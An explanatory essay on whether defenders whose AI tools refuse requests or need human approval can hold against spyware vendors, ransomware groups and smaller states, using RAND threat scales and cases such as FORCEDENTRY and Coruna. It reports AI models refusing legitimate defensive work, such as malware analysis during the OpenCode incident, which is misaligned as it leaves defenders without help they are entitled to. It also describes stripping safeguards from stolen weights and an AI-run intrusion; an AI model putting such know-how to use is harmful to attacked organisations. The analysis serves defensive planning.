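# Middle-tier adversaries: spyware vendors, crime organisations and smaller states against restricted AI defenders

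## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

A middle-tier adversary is an organisation with far more staff, money and patience than a terrorist cell or a lone hacker, but far less than a leading state's intelligence services. Commercial spyware vendors, large ransomware groups, drug cartels and smaller states all fall in this range. Such an organisation's ability to attack computer networks used to depend mostly on how many skilled people it could hire. AI models that find software flaws and write code to exploit them have made it less dependent on hiring, and an organisation that steals, buys or downloads a strong model may be able to use it without restrictions.

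The organisations under attack also use AI, usually with restrictions. The developer may have trained the model to decline certain tasks or may offer the full version only to approved customers, or the organisation's own rules may require a person to sign off before the AI acts. An organisation with any of these restrictions is a capability-restricted defender. The question is whether this kind of defender can protect itself against a middle-tier adversary whose AI has no such limits.

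Suppose three organisations defend themselves with AI that refuses some requests or needs human approval to act, while their attackers use AI with neither restriction. A hospital uses its AI to watch its network for ransomware. When the security team finds a suspicious program and asks the AI to take it apart, the AI declines because the request resembles one from somebody building such a program. A phone maker uses AI to search its operating system for flaws that a spyware company would pay for. The AI finds one but will not demonstrate that an attacker could use it, so the engineers lack the information they need to decide how quickly to fix it. A power company lets its AI propose changes to the control network, but an engineer must approve each one, which causes delays at night.

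SBS's *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, a Korean broadcaster's account of an Axios report, describes a case close to the hospital's. In October 2026, intruders attacked OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, for 48 hours without a break. Leading AI models helped with the investigation at first, but began to refuse once the team was handling code that might be malicious. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had the same problem in July, and the consultant Lukasz Olejnik told CNA, in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, that restricting defenders while attackers keep capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage". OpenCode survived the attack, with 1.4% of its console's users affected, so the case is evidence that defenders can meet refusals in the middle of an attack, but it doesn't show that refusals decide the outcome.

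### Why the middle tier is the hard case

The answer is fairly easy for the least capable attackers. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that an OC2 attacker might be one proficient person with a few weeks, a budget of up to $10,000 and their own equipment. A strong model lets that person attempt more, but a hospital with a security team still has more people, time and money, and can manage without some of its AI's help.

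Nobody expects a private defender to hold off the top capacity class alone. RAND also set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop the capacity class of the same number, and wrote them for AI companies guarding their own models. Even for those companies, *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) judged that the highest level will almost certainly require extensive collaboration with national security agencies, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach it. If a rich AI laboratory needs the state's help against a great power, a regional hospital does too, so the useful question about such attackers is what the government should do.

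For middle-tier adversaries, comparing budgets tells us very little about who will win. A large phone maker is far richer than any spyware vendor, but it has to protect every phone it has sold, while the vendor needs only one working way in. A hospital chain may well outspend a ransomware group, but the group chooses which hospital to attack and when. A smaller state can wait for years and has little reason to fear arrest. Because resources don't clearly favour either side, the AI each side uses could plausibly decide the outcome.

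Some analysts would say that the middle tier is not an open question. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), contributors from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute write that no public or private actor can keep up alone once reconnaissance and intrusion run at machine pace. They were responding to a single campaign, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. That falls well short of showing that a power company loses to a criminal gang, but it does count against assuming that the middle tier is just the bottom tier with a larger budget.

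The middle tier has three kinds of actor. Commercial spyware vendors find or buy ways into phones and computers and sell the access, mainly to governments. Crime organisations attack for profit. They include ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays, and cartels that want surveillance to protect a physical trade. Smaller states run their own hacking units for espionage, money or sabotage, with smaller budgets and less technical depth than the leading powers.

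### Models, and who can run them

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. RAND focused on protecting weights because a thief who has them needs little else to get a working model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a 2024 model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). The thief avoids the cost of training, which for GPT-4 was a reported $78 million.

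Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so an attacker has no need to steal them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, a term that also covers such things as source code and training data. The weights matter most to an attacker.

An unrestricted model is one whose user faces no refusals, monitoring or usage policy. An adversary who holds the weights avoids most of these restrictions, but not necessarily all of them. Monitoring and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a copy run elsewhere. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that limits on content and use, however, often reside in the weights themselves, and that an adversary who obtains the weights could strip them out. "Unrestricted" describes what the user is permitted to do, not how capable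 the model is. A ransomware group may be running a model that refuses nothing but is a year behind the hospital's. A large part of an assessor's job is to work out whether the hospital's better model, with its refusals, beats the group's weaker one without them.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy part of its ability. It requires many outputs but no access to the weights, so access keys are valuable to anyone trying to copy a model. The OpenCode intruders took some customers' keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google services, and OpenCode linked the breach to a "large-scale distillation attack".

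An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so that it takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Anthropic emphasises that agents run autonomously for long periods and complete complex tasks largely without human intervention, in a description quoted in Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Agents matter most to organisations short of skilled staff, which include many middle-tier adversaries and nearly all hospitals.

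### Flaws, and who finds them first

A zero-day is a software flaw that someone exploits before the software's maker has released a fix. Bengio and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as a flaw the maker does not know about. The wider definition suits this question better, because a hospital running the software is just as exposed when the maker knows about the flaw but has not yet released a fix.

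Attackers and defenders can use the same search for software flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, found two previously unknown flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and at least five in a popular mobile operating system. OpenAI reported the browser flaws to Google, which issued a fix. A spyware vendor with the same model could have sold such flaws instead of reporting them.

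Access lag is the time between a particular defender's first use of an AI capability and a particular adversary's, so it can differ widely between defenders who face the same adversary. For example, Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations a restricted model that is strong at finding flaws. Apple was among the launch partners in April 2026, but regional hospitals and rural electric cooperatives were not, as HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* complained. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further organisations, some in power and healthcare, and forecast that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

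If an adversary gets such a model as soon as those companies do, a phone maker with access since April has a lag of roughly 8 to 14 months, and a power company that joined in June has a lag of roughly 6 to 12. A hospital that never joined has no lead, and its lag is negative if the adversary gets the capability first. The forecast was about rival companies, not criminals, so theft would shorten these lags, and they would grow if the rivals also restricted access.

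### Three kinds of restriction

It helps to sort restrictions by who could lift them.

Some are built into the model, and only further training, or a different model, removes them. OpenAI tested how often its models respond to advanced requests of the kind that attackers and professional testers both make. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them. With the outside screening removed for approved defenders it completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. For these requests, then, nearly all of the restriction sat inside the model. (OpenAI ran the test itself, and chose requests from the offensive end of security work, so the figures say little about an ordinary task such as reading logs.)

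The provider imposes a second kind of restriction through refusals and access rules, which it can lift for one customer and keep for another. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue approval, for example, is meant for vetted defenders. Under the rules OpenAI published in November 2026, a hospital with this approval gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but faces the same safeguards as any other customer on the stronger Astra models. Fewer refusals on Astra require a higher tier, Daybreak Red, for which individuals cannot apply. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* describes such programmes as a new centre of power, since AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced capabilities.

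Trained and screened refusals look alike to a security team, and studies often count them together. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, found that 12.2% of legitimate requests from student teams in a US cyber-defence competition were refused outright, whether through training or screening. An assessor still has to separate the two, because an application form can fix only one of them.

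The third kind is required human approval, which the defender can usually lift alone. For example, the power company's engineer must confirm each change to the control network. Bengio and colleagues call this a human in the loop, where people review and approve actions before the system carries them out. Approval takes time, but it guards mainly against the defender's own AI, which might cut off a town while trying to protect it. OpenAI recommends adding human oversight for higher-risk work, even to the approved defenders who get its least restricted models.

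### What it means to hold

A defence holds if it keeps losses recoverable and prevents lasting control of critical systems. It does not have to prevent every breach.

Almost every large organisation would fail a test of "no breaches", with or without restrictions on its AI, so the test cannot show an assessor how much the restrictions weaken its defence. Part of the reason is that once a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can start exploiting systems that lack it, while the organisations using the software may have thousands or even millions of machines to update. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that installing fixes is already difficult for hospitals and public utilities, where patching disrupts the work. RAND's security levels don't require perfect security either. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises the third level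 as a system that can "likely thwart" cybercrime syndicates, and the fifth as one that could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations.

An attack that locks the hospital's booking system for two days is disruptive, but the defence has held if the hospital can restore the system cleanly from backups. It has failed if the backups are lost too, or if the intruders keep administrator access and can return at will. The power company's defence can survive a breach in which office email is stolen, but it has failed if an intruder keeps the ability to switch substations, even if this never causes an outage.

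Holding is harder to define for the phone maker, because a journalist cannot undo the loss once a spyware customer has read their messages. For the maker, holding has to mean finding and closing each route quickly enough that no vendor keeps standing access to its phones in general. Someone responsible for the journalist's safety should use a stricter standard, and may reach a different verdict from the same facts.

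The break point is the combination of adversary resources, access lag and defender delay at which the defence fails. Defender delay is the time a defender takes to act on what it knows. AI restrictions cause only part of that delay, and lifting every refusal would not by itself get a fix installed on a hospital ward's equipment. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June 2026, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and patching them.

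### The order of the assessment

The steps go in this order because each one needs the answer to the one before.

1. Rank the adversary by its resources: people, money, time and existing access.
2. Examine the kind of organisation it is, since a spyware vendor, a ransomware group, a cartel and a smaller state want different things and fail in different ways.
3. Establish which model it can obtain and run, by download, purchase, distillation or theft, and how far that model lags behind the defender's.
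4. Work out what the defender's restrictions cost it, keeping the three kinds apart.
5. Compare attack with defence using test results and real incidents, including what a period of earlier access is worth.
6. Locate the break point, and ask how close the defender already is to it.

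## How to rank an adversary by resources

The operational capacity classes in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* classify individual operations rather than the organisations behind them. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks targets it cares little about, but can count as OC3 when it puts ten good people on one victim for months. To use the scale, an assessor has to estimate the resources an adversary would commit to a particular defender, which are usually much less than its total resources.

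| Class | People | Budget for the operation | Time | Expertise and starting position | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Up to $1,000 | Several days | Limited professional expertise, no infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
| OC2 | 1 | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Broadly capable in information security, personal infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
| OC3 | 10 | Up to $1 million | Several months | Experienced professionals, major attack infrastructure, no access (insiders have access but far fewer resources) | SL3 |
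| OC4 | 100 | Up to $10 million | A year | Experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover and interception | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Up to $1 billion | Years | Expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, access built up over decades, state resources | SL5 |

The figures are upper limits, so an operation with 15 people and $2 million is too large for OC3 and counts as OC4, alongside the operations of many foreign intelligence agencies. RAND gives each class a title, such as "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats" for OC3, but the definition takes precedence where the two conflict. The insiders in OC3 are people such as disgruntled researchers, who have little money but already have access. They are in the same class as the syndicates because robust protection against either takes about the same investment.

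The headcounts in these definitions measure ability. An operation belongs to a class if it is "comparable to" a given number of professionals, so three people with a strong AI model belong in OC3 if they can do the work of ten. AI can therefore move an organisation up the scale without any change to the definitions. The assessor has to estimate how many professionals the model replaces. That number will differ by task, since a model that finds software flaws does little to help a group bribe a hospital employee.

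RAND matched a security level to each class of attacker. It generally put each protective measure in the lowest level whose attackers had a realistic chance of carrying out the attack that the measure guards against, then revised the result with experts. SL2 means applying the basics everywhere, including email security, password rules and a second login step, but it does not cover insiders. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme and assumes that attackers may already hold a zero-day. The levels are meant for companies guarding model weights, so a hospital can borrow the general measures, but the level numbers are only a rough guide for it.

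### How RAND scored each class

The levels depend on estimates of what each class can do. RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to a model's weights, from phishing to an armed break-in. It scored each vector from 1 to 5 for every class. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%.

The scores are expert judgements. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 staff at leading AI companies and six national security officials. The experts proposed scores, commented on drafts and argued over them in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published figures are a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average.

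The experts were judging a single operation, so an adversary who tries repeatedly has better odds, which matters later for the break point. The victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection. An attack succeeded if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. Each score also stands for whichever member of the class is best at that attack, which flatters OC3 in particular. Its high scores for bribery and for finding zero-days may belong to quite different organisations, and a real syndicate may be good at only one of the two. (A note under the scores speaks instead of an "arbitrary" actor from the class, which is hard to square with this.)

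| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale (a ready supply) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (planting an employee) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

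RAND concluded that eight of the 38 vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but likely feasible for OC4 or OC5. That count is approximate, since nine rows fit if military takeover is included, which scores above 1 only for OC5, and the number of vectors that only states could use is about a dozen in the study's introduction. "Infeasible" is also a strong word for a score that allows up to a one-in-five chance. Most of these attacks need people in the right place or power over the victim. Examples are planting an employee and getting past a building's access controls. A better AI model would probably not help much with either, so AI is more likely to close the gap between classes in digital attacks.

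The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Their opinions varied particularly on direct access to zero-days at scale, as opposed to finding one for a specific operation. This makes the middle tier harder to assess, because few other entries separate OC3 from OC4 so sharply. RAND also thought its scores were more likely to be too low than too high, partly because most operations by well-resourced states never become public.

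The scores date from 2024, and some are out of date. RAND put an asterisk on seven vectors that it thought might change very quickly, including social engineering and attacks on AI systems themselves. Finding zero-days has no asterisk, but AI models have since found previously unknown flaws in the Chrome browser. OC2 attackers score 2 on that vector, which is probably too low for those who can run such a model without restrictions.

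### What changed in 2026

RAND used the scale again in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is about how AI companies could protect the techniques behind their models, rather than the weights. It reprints the five class definitions unchanged and keeps the nine categories of attack and the 1-to-5 scores. It separates the security levels for techniques from those for weights, so a company can choose a different level for each. It lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new, such as drawing secrets out of staff in conversation.

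Twenty experts took part, and attacks through people worried them most. They also judged several attacks feasible for every class, even OC1, including social engineering, using exposed passwords and tampering with the outside software a company builds on. In 2024 such tampering had scored only 1 for OC1. The change suggests that ranking matters little for the simplest attacks, since almost any adversary can use a working password that a power company leaves exposed. It doesn't prove that tampering has become easier, because the two studies concerned different assets and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted yes-or-no answers into scores.

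### Six attributes instead of one scale

A single scale works well only if an adversary's strengths rise together. RAND acknowledged that it was simplifying, and advised readers to pick the closest class and adjust where their adversary differs. James Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, rates an adversary separately on six attributes. Zhang had surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found little consistency. Google DeepMind's policy refers to RAND's OC3 groups, while others use terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them.

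In this scheme, technical sophistication means skill with AI models specifically. An actor at the second of its five tiers can run its own model, and one at the fourth can alter the weights. Domain knowledge is what the actor knows about hacking, or another harmful field, without AI's help. The remaining attributes are organisation, infrastructure (what the actor already has), money (what it could still acquire) and time horizon.

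Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers had spent. The September 11 attacks, which cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, fall in the third tier, and the campaigns of the Conti ransomware group fall in the fourth. He drew the organisation tiers from research on terrorist groups. For time, he used terrorist planning periods and how long intruders stay in a network before anyone notices (a median of 14 days in 2025), though he accepts that these measure different phases of an attack.

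This evidence separates small actors better than large ones. The top money tier starts at $10 million and has no upper limit, so a company with $50 million and a state with $1 billion get the same rating. Zhang calls that tier preliminary. Rating also takes judgement. In one of his examples, Zhang rates a gang of five with rented infrastructure as "dedicated", although his definition of that tier requires the actor to own and control what it uses.

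### One group, ranked both ways

If a private group with 100 people and $50 million a year puts everyone on one target for a year, the operation matches OC4 in people and time and has five times the budget. It is still far below OC5, which allows ten times as many people and twenty times as much money. The group also lacks the state resources in OC4's definition, so its operation ranks as OC4 without fully meeting that definition.

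Now suppose the group splits into ten teams of ten, each running two six-month operations a year. Each operation then gets $2.5 million, which is OC3 in people and time but above OC3 in money. The group is close to OC4 against the target it wants most, and a well-funded OC3 against everyone else. A phone maker should prepare for an adversary close to OC4 if the group's whole business depends on hacking its phones, while a hospital that is one of hundreds of possible victims can reasonably plan for a well-funded OC3.

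The group is also unusually rich for its size. It has $500,000 per person per year, while OC4's figures work out at $100,000. RAND gives $500,000 as an example of what it might cost to buy or develop a way into Chrome. That price is half of an OC3 operation's budget but 1% of what this group spends in a year, so the group can buy flaws that its own staff can't find.

Headcount and money determine only half of the six attributes. The rest depend on who the 100 people are. The illustrative ratings below compare a group of professional hackers with a group of smugglers that has the same headcount and money.

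| Attribute | Lowest to highest tier | Hackers | Smugglers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Uses existing AI tools, to redefining what is possible (1 to 5) | 3 | 1 |
| Domain knowledge | No knowledge of hacking, to mastery (1 to 5) | 5 | 1 |
| Organisation | A few people sharing all tasks, to an institution of 100 or more (1 to 5) | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Infrastructure | Public resources, to large facilities of its own (1 to 4) | 3 | 1 |
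| Money | Under $1,000, to over $10 million (1 to 5) | 5 | 5 |
| Time horizon | Under a day, to over six months (1 to 5) | 5 | 5 |

A group of exactly 100 people could score either 4 or 5 for organisation, because it falls on the boundary. The choice depends on whether the group's knowledge would survive if the people who hold it left.

Ranking the smugglers on a single scale can mislead, because they rate as high as a state in money but none of them can hack. RAND's definition requires experience in relevant professions, so 100 smugglers don't count as 100 professionals, and a hospital might rank them OC2. It would then aim for SL2, which does not cover insiders, and the smugglers could bribe an employee. Bribery scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3. Ranking them OC4 for their money would be too high, since the hospital would prepare for technical attacks they cannot carry out.

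Zhang points out that an actor without expertise may depend on AI for tasks that an expert finds routine, while an expert needs only marginal help. An unrestricted model would therefore add more to the smugglers' capabilities than to the hackers'. The smugglers are in the bottom tier of technical sophistication and could not run a downloaded model themselves, but they could afford to hire someone who can.

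### The gap between OC3 and OC4

The budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4, compared with a hundredfold for the steps on either side. Middle-tier adversaries are hard to rank because OC4 also adds people, new professions and state resources, and an adversary may well have some of these without the others. A private company may have the money but no legal cover, while a smaller state with legal cover may not have $10 million for one operation. Like most of the middle tier, both fall between the two definitions.

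Placing an adversary on the wrong side of the line between the third and fourth levels is expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company protecting the techniques behind AI models could probably reach the third level within a recognisable corporate structure. They expect the fourth to require measures such as isolated networks, shielded rooms and limits on staff travel. Few hospitals could operate under such measures.

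The individual scores offer a way round the problem. On 14 of the 38 vectors, RAND gave OC3 and OC4 the same score, and on another 18 they differ by one point. Only six differ by two:

- direct access to zero-days at scale
- finding less secure copies of sensitive data
- eavesdropping and wiretaps
- getting past physical access controls
- planting an employee
- using leverage over the organisation itself

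An assessor who can't decide between OC3 and OC4 can ask which of these six the adversary could manage, without choosing a label. The imagined hackers could probably buy a supply of zero-days, but they probably could not tap a power company's communications without a state's help.

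## Assessing commercial spyware vendors

A commercial spyware vendor resembles the hackers in that example far more than the smugglers. It employs professionals who break into phones full time, and it sells the results to governments, most of which could not do the work themselves. Its place on RAND's scale depends largely on its supply of zero-days, because ready access to them is one of the six attacks on which OC3 and OC4 differ by two points.

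### How a flaw becomes a product

Spyware vendors find some of the software flaws they use and buy others from independent researchers or brokers. One flaw seldom gives full control of a modern phone, because apps are isolated from each other and from the operating system, so vendors chain several exploits together. The first runs code in a browser or messaging app, and others break out of that app and take over the operating system to install the spyware. A one-click attack requires the target to open a link, while a zero-click attack requires no action from the target.

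The chain also needs upkeep, because a new phone model or software update can break it. A government customer pays for this continuing work as much as for the original flaws. Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit, uses 23 exploits, forming five complete chains, to cover the iPhone software that Apple released between September 2019 and December 2023. It checks the phone's model and software version before selecting an exploit.

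Some products are simpler. Google's analysts found image files that exploited a flaw in a single Samsung component. That flaw alone let the attackers reach every picture and video on the phone without controlling the whole device.

Figures on the vendors' finances are rough because they come mostly from court testimony, leaked offers and press reports. At the 2025 trial of WhatsApp's suit against NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, NSO's managers testified that European governments had paid about $7 million for the ability to hack 15 phones at a time. NSO and its parent company had between 350 and 380 employees, and the unit that finds flaws and builds exploits spent about $59 million in 2024. In a leaked offer, Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, asked €8 million for ten simultaneous infections. Candiru, another Israeli vendor, proposed a €16 million contract for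 monitoring ten devices at once, and a former employee said in a lawsuit that its sales reached nearly $30 million within two years of its founding. A US investment firm reportedly paid $500 million for Paragon in 2024, with more to follow if the company met its targets.

Customers pay roughly half a million dollars or more for each phone they have under surveillance at one time, so they have to choose their targets carefully. A journalist or an opposition politician may be worth that much to a government, but an ordinary hospital employee almost never is.

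### What the 2025 counts show

Google's threat analysts counted 90 zero-days that attackers are known to have used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, 2026). Google could attribute 42 of the 90. It linked 18 of them certainly or probably to commercial vendors (The Record, *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, 2026). State espionage groups accounted for 15 and financially motivated criminals for nine. 2025 was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to vendors than to state espionage groups.

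The vendors' lead is fragile, since the order would reverse if just four of the 48 unattributed flaws belonged to state groups and none to vendors. *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reports a similar lead among firm attributions alone, with 15 for vendors and 12 for states. The vendors' total also includes flaws exploited by their customers, who are mainly governments, so Google is to some extent comparing states that buy their exploits with states that build their own.

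The figures count flaws rather than attacks or victims. This inflates the vendors' share, because several of the exploit chains for phones that researchers found in 2025 used three or more flaws each. Eighteen flaws could amount to only a few products. A state group, by contrast, may get into a company through one flaw in a firewall.

The count also depends on what researchers can detect. Charrier and colleagues note that researchers recovered more complete phone chains in 2025 than in earlier years, which raised the number of mobile flaws from 9 to 15. They also think their figure of 14 for network edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, is probably too low, because most of these devices cannot run software that detects intruders. State groups favour these devices, while vendors have become better at hiding.

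The count is still good evidence that vendors have a regular supply of zero-days, which RAND's experts thought unlikely for a typical OC3 operation. Vendors concentrated on phones and browsers, while just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security appliances. A phone maker should therefore treat vendors as a main adversary. A hospital or power company has less to fear from them on its own network, although one of their customers might still target the phone of a particular executive or engineer.

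### The engineering behind FORCEDENTRY

Counts don't measure how difficult an exploit was to build. The best public example of a difficult one is FORCEDENTRY, a zero-click exploit that NSO used against Apple's iMessage. Citizen Lab (2021), a research group at the University of Toronto, discovered it on a Saudi activist's phone. The exploit worked against Apple's phones, computers and watches, and Citizen Lab believed NSO had been using it since at least February 2021. Apple released a fix on 13 September, so NSO's customers had use of it for about seven months, perhaps longer.

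NSO Group's FORCEDENTRY exploit arrived as a PDF file disguised as a GIF image. The phone's image software could perform simple logical operations on groups of pixels, but it was never meant to run programs. NSO's engineers combined these operations into a small virtual computer inside the image decoder and used it to continue the attack. SecurityWeek quotes Ian Beer and Samuel Groß of Project Zero, Google's zero-day research team, who ranked the exploit among the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen. The Mac Observer's *Google's Project Zero Deep Dives into NSO Group 'FORCEDENTRY' Exploit* also quotes them as saying that NSO's capabilities rivalled those "previously thought to be accessible to only a handful of nation states".

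Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes a later NSO zero-click attack that also relied on a flaw in an image-compression format. The analyst first guessed that NSO had reused the approach from FORCEDENTRY, but this was completely wrong. That NSO built two different exploits suggests that its success came from a team with lasting skill rather than one lucky discovery.

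Neither case proves that every vendor is this good, and FORCEDENTRY shows what NSO could do in 2021. But FORCEDENTRY does suggest that finding a flaw is only part of the work. An AI model that found the flaw but could not build the exploit would have saved NSO some effort, though probably not the hardest part.

### Whether vendors use AI to find flaws

There is little direct public evidence that commercial spyware vendors use AI to find flaws or write exploits. Charrier and colleagues forecast that attackers will use AI in 2026 to speed up both tasks, as well as reconnaissance, but they describe no vendor doing so. One of NSO's co-founders now sells AI to governments, but that is a different business. The closest evidence is in the Coruna kit, where some code comments look as if a language model wrote them. However, those comments are in a cryptocurrency-stealing component that criminals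 were using with the kit, not in the iPhone exploits.

The lack of evidence should not reassure a phone maker much. Investigators can learn from a captured exploit how an attack works, but seldom how anyone found the flaw. They also take time to discover exploits. If a vendor began using AI in the spring of 2026 and hid its exploits for as long as NSO hid FORCEDENTRY, the first of them might not become public until the end of the year or later.

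Spyware vendors have good reason to use AI to find flaws. OpenAI's specialised model has already found some in a browser and a mobile operating system, the products that vendors attack. A vendor also has the experts to direct such a model and discard its mistakes, so it could turn a list of possible flaws into working exploits sooner than most buyers could. The most immediate benefit might be in maintaining existing exploit chains. When Apple's fix disables one exploit in a chain, the vendor needs to replace only that exploit, and AI could shorten the search.

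The phone maker benefits from the same search. A chain of six exploits fails if the maker fixes any flaw that the vendor cannot replace, so the maker doesn't have to find all six. An AI that will not demonstrate an attack reduces this advantage, because the maker's engineers may not realise that a flaw would complete a chain.

### How exploits reach weaker actors

A vendor's skill matters even to defenders its customers would never target, because its exploits can be copied and resold. The best-documented leak came from Trenchant, a division of the US defence company L3Harris that develops hacking tools for governments. Its former general manager, Peter Williams, admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, identifies the broker as Operation Zero,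 which claims to resell to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

Williams was sentenced to 87 months in prison in February 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* quotes a prosecutor who put his sales at up to $4 million, and records Williams's admission that the theft had cost his employer $35 million. That is at most $500,000 in sales per component, the same amount RAND gave as an example price for a way into Chrome. A smaller state or a rich criminal group could afford that. The contracts also provided for support after the sale. Operation Zero then sold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to a US Treasury statement quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

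The Coruna kit spread further, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it to three successive users during 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance vendor was using parts of it. By the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against selected visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites, where it attacked iPhone users in any location and searched their phones for cryptocurrency wallets.

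Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. The kit's origin is also uncertain. The security firm iVerify, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), describes Coruna as a capability that spread from commercial vendors to states and then to criminals, but also sees similarities to tools linked to the US government. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, according to an extract published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Google does not make that claim, and none of this shows that Williams sold it.

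Coruna was already old when criminals obtained it. It worked on iPhone software up to version 17.2.1, and Apple had fixed the newest of its browser flaws in January 2024. The criminal campaign therefore threatened only phones that were almost two years behind on updates. The kit also stopped running on phones in Lockdown Mode, an Apple setting that switches off features attackers often exploit. A hospital could have protected its staff from Coruna without AI by requiring them to update their phones.

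Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a second, much less reassuring case, in which several groups used DarkSword, a chain of six iPhone flaws, at nearly the same time. An unidentified group used it against people in Saudi Arabia in November 2025. The Turkish vendor PARS Defense was linked to attacks in Turkey that month and in Malaysia in January. The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna was using DarkSword in Ukraine by December. Apple fixed most of the flaws before iOS 26.3 and the rest in that release.

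The group in Saudi Arabia could not have been very familiar with the code. Its version sometimes chose the wrong exploit for the target phone, and Google thinks part of that version may date from months before the group acquired or used it. A buyer can evidently use an exploit chain without the skill of the people who built it.

A purchase like this raises an adversary's score on only one kind of attack. The gain may be temporary, since a buyer who can't repair the exploit chain loses it when Apple fixes the flaws. However, Google warns that the groups with Coruna have also acquired its techniques and could combine them with newly discovered flaws. A capable, unrestricted model would probably help most with that step, because the buyer could give it a working example to adapt.

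A flaw can remain useful to spyware vendors after it has been patched. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* (2026) reports that Citizen Lab found Pegasus infections from December 2025 and January 2026 on the activist's phone. The attack used an exploit that the researchers believed Apple had fixed in April 2025, so the phone was presumably running older software.

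### What has restrained vendors

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. The listing also damages a vendor's reputation with customers and investors, but it does not prohibit foreign governments from buying Pegasus.

In WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO, the court found that NSO had misused WhatsApp's systems to target 1,400 users, and a jury awarded about $168 million in damages in 2025. That October, Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. Mealey's' *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) gives the final judgment as $4,447,190, which is less than one European customer used to pay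 for Pegasus.

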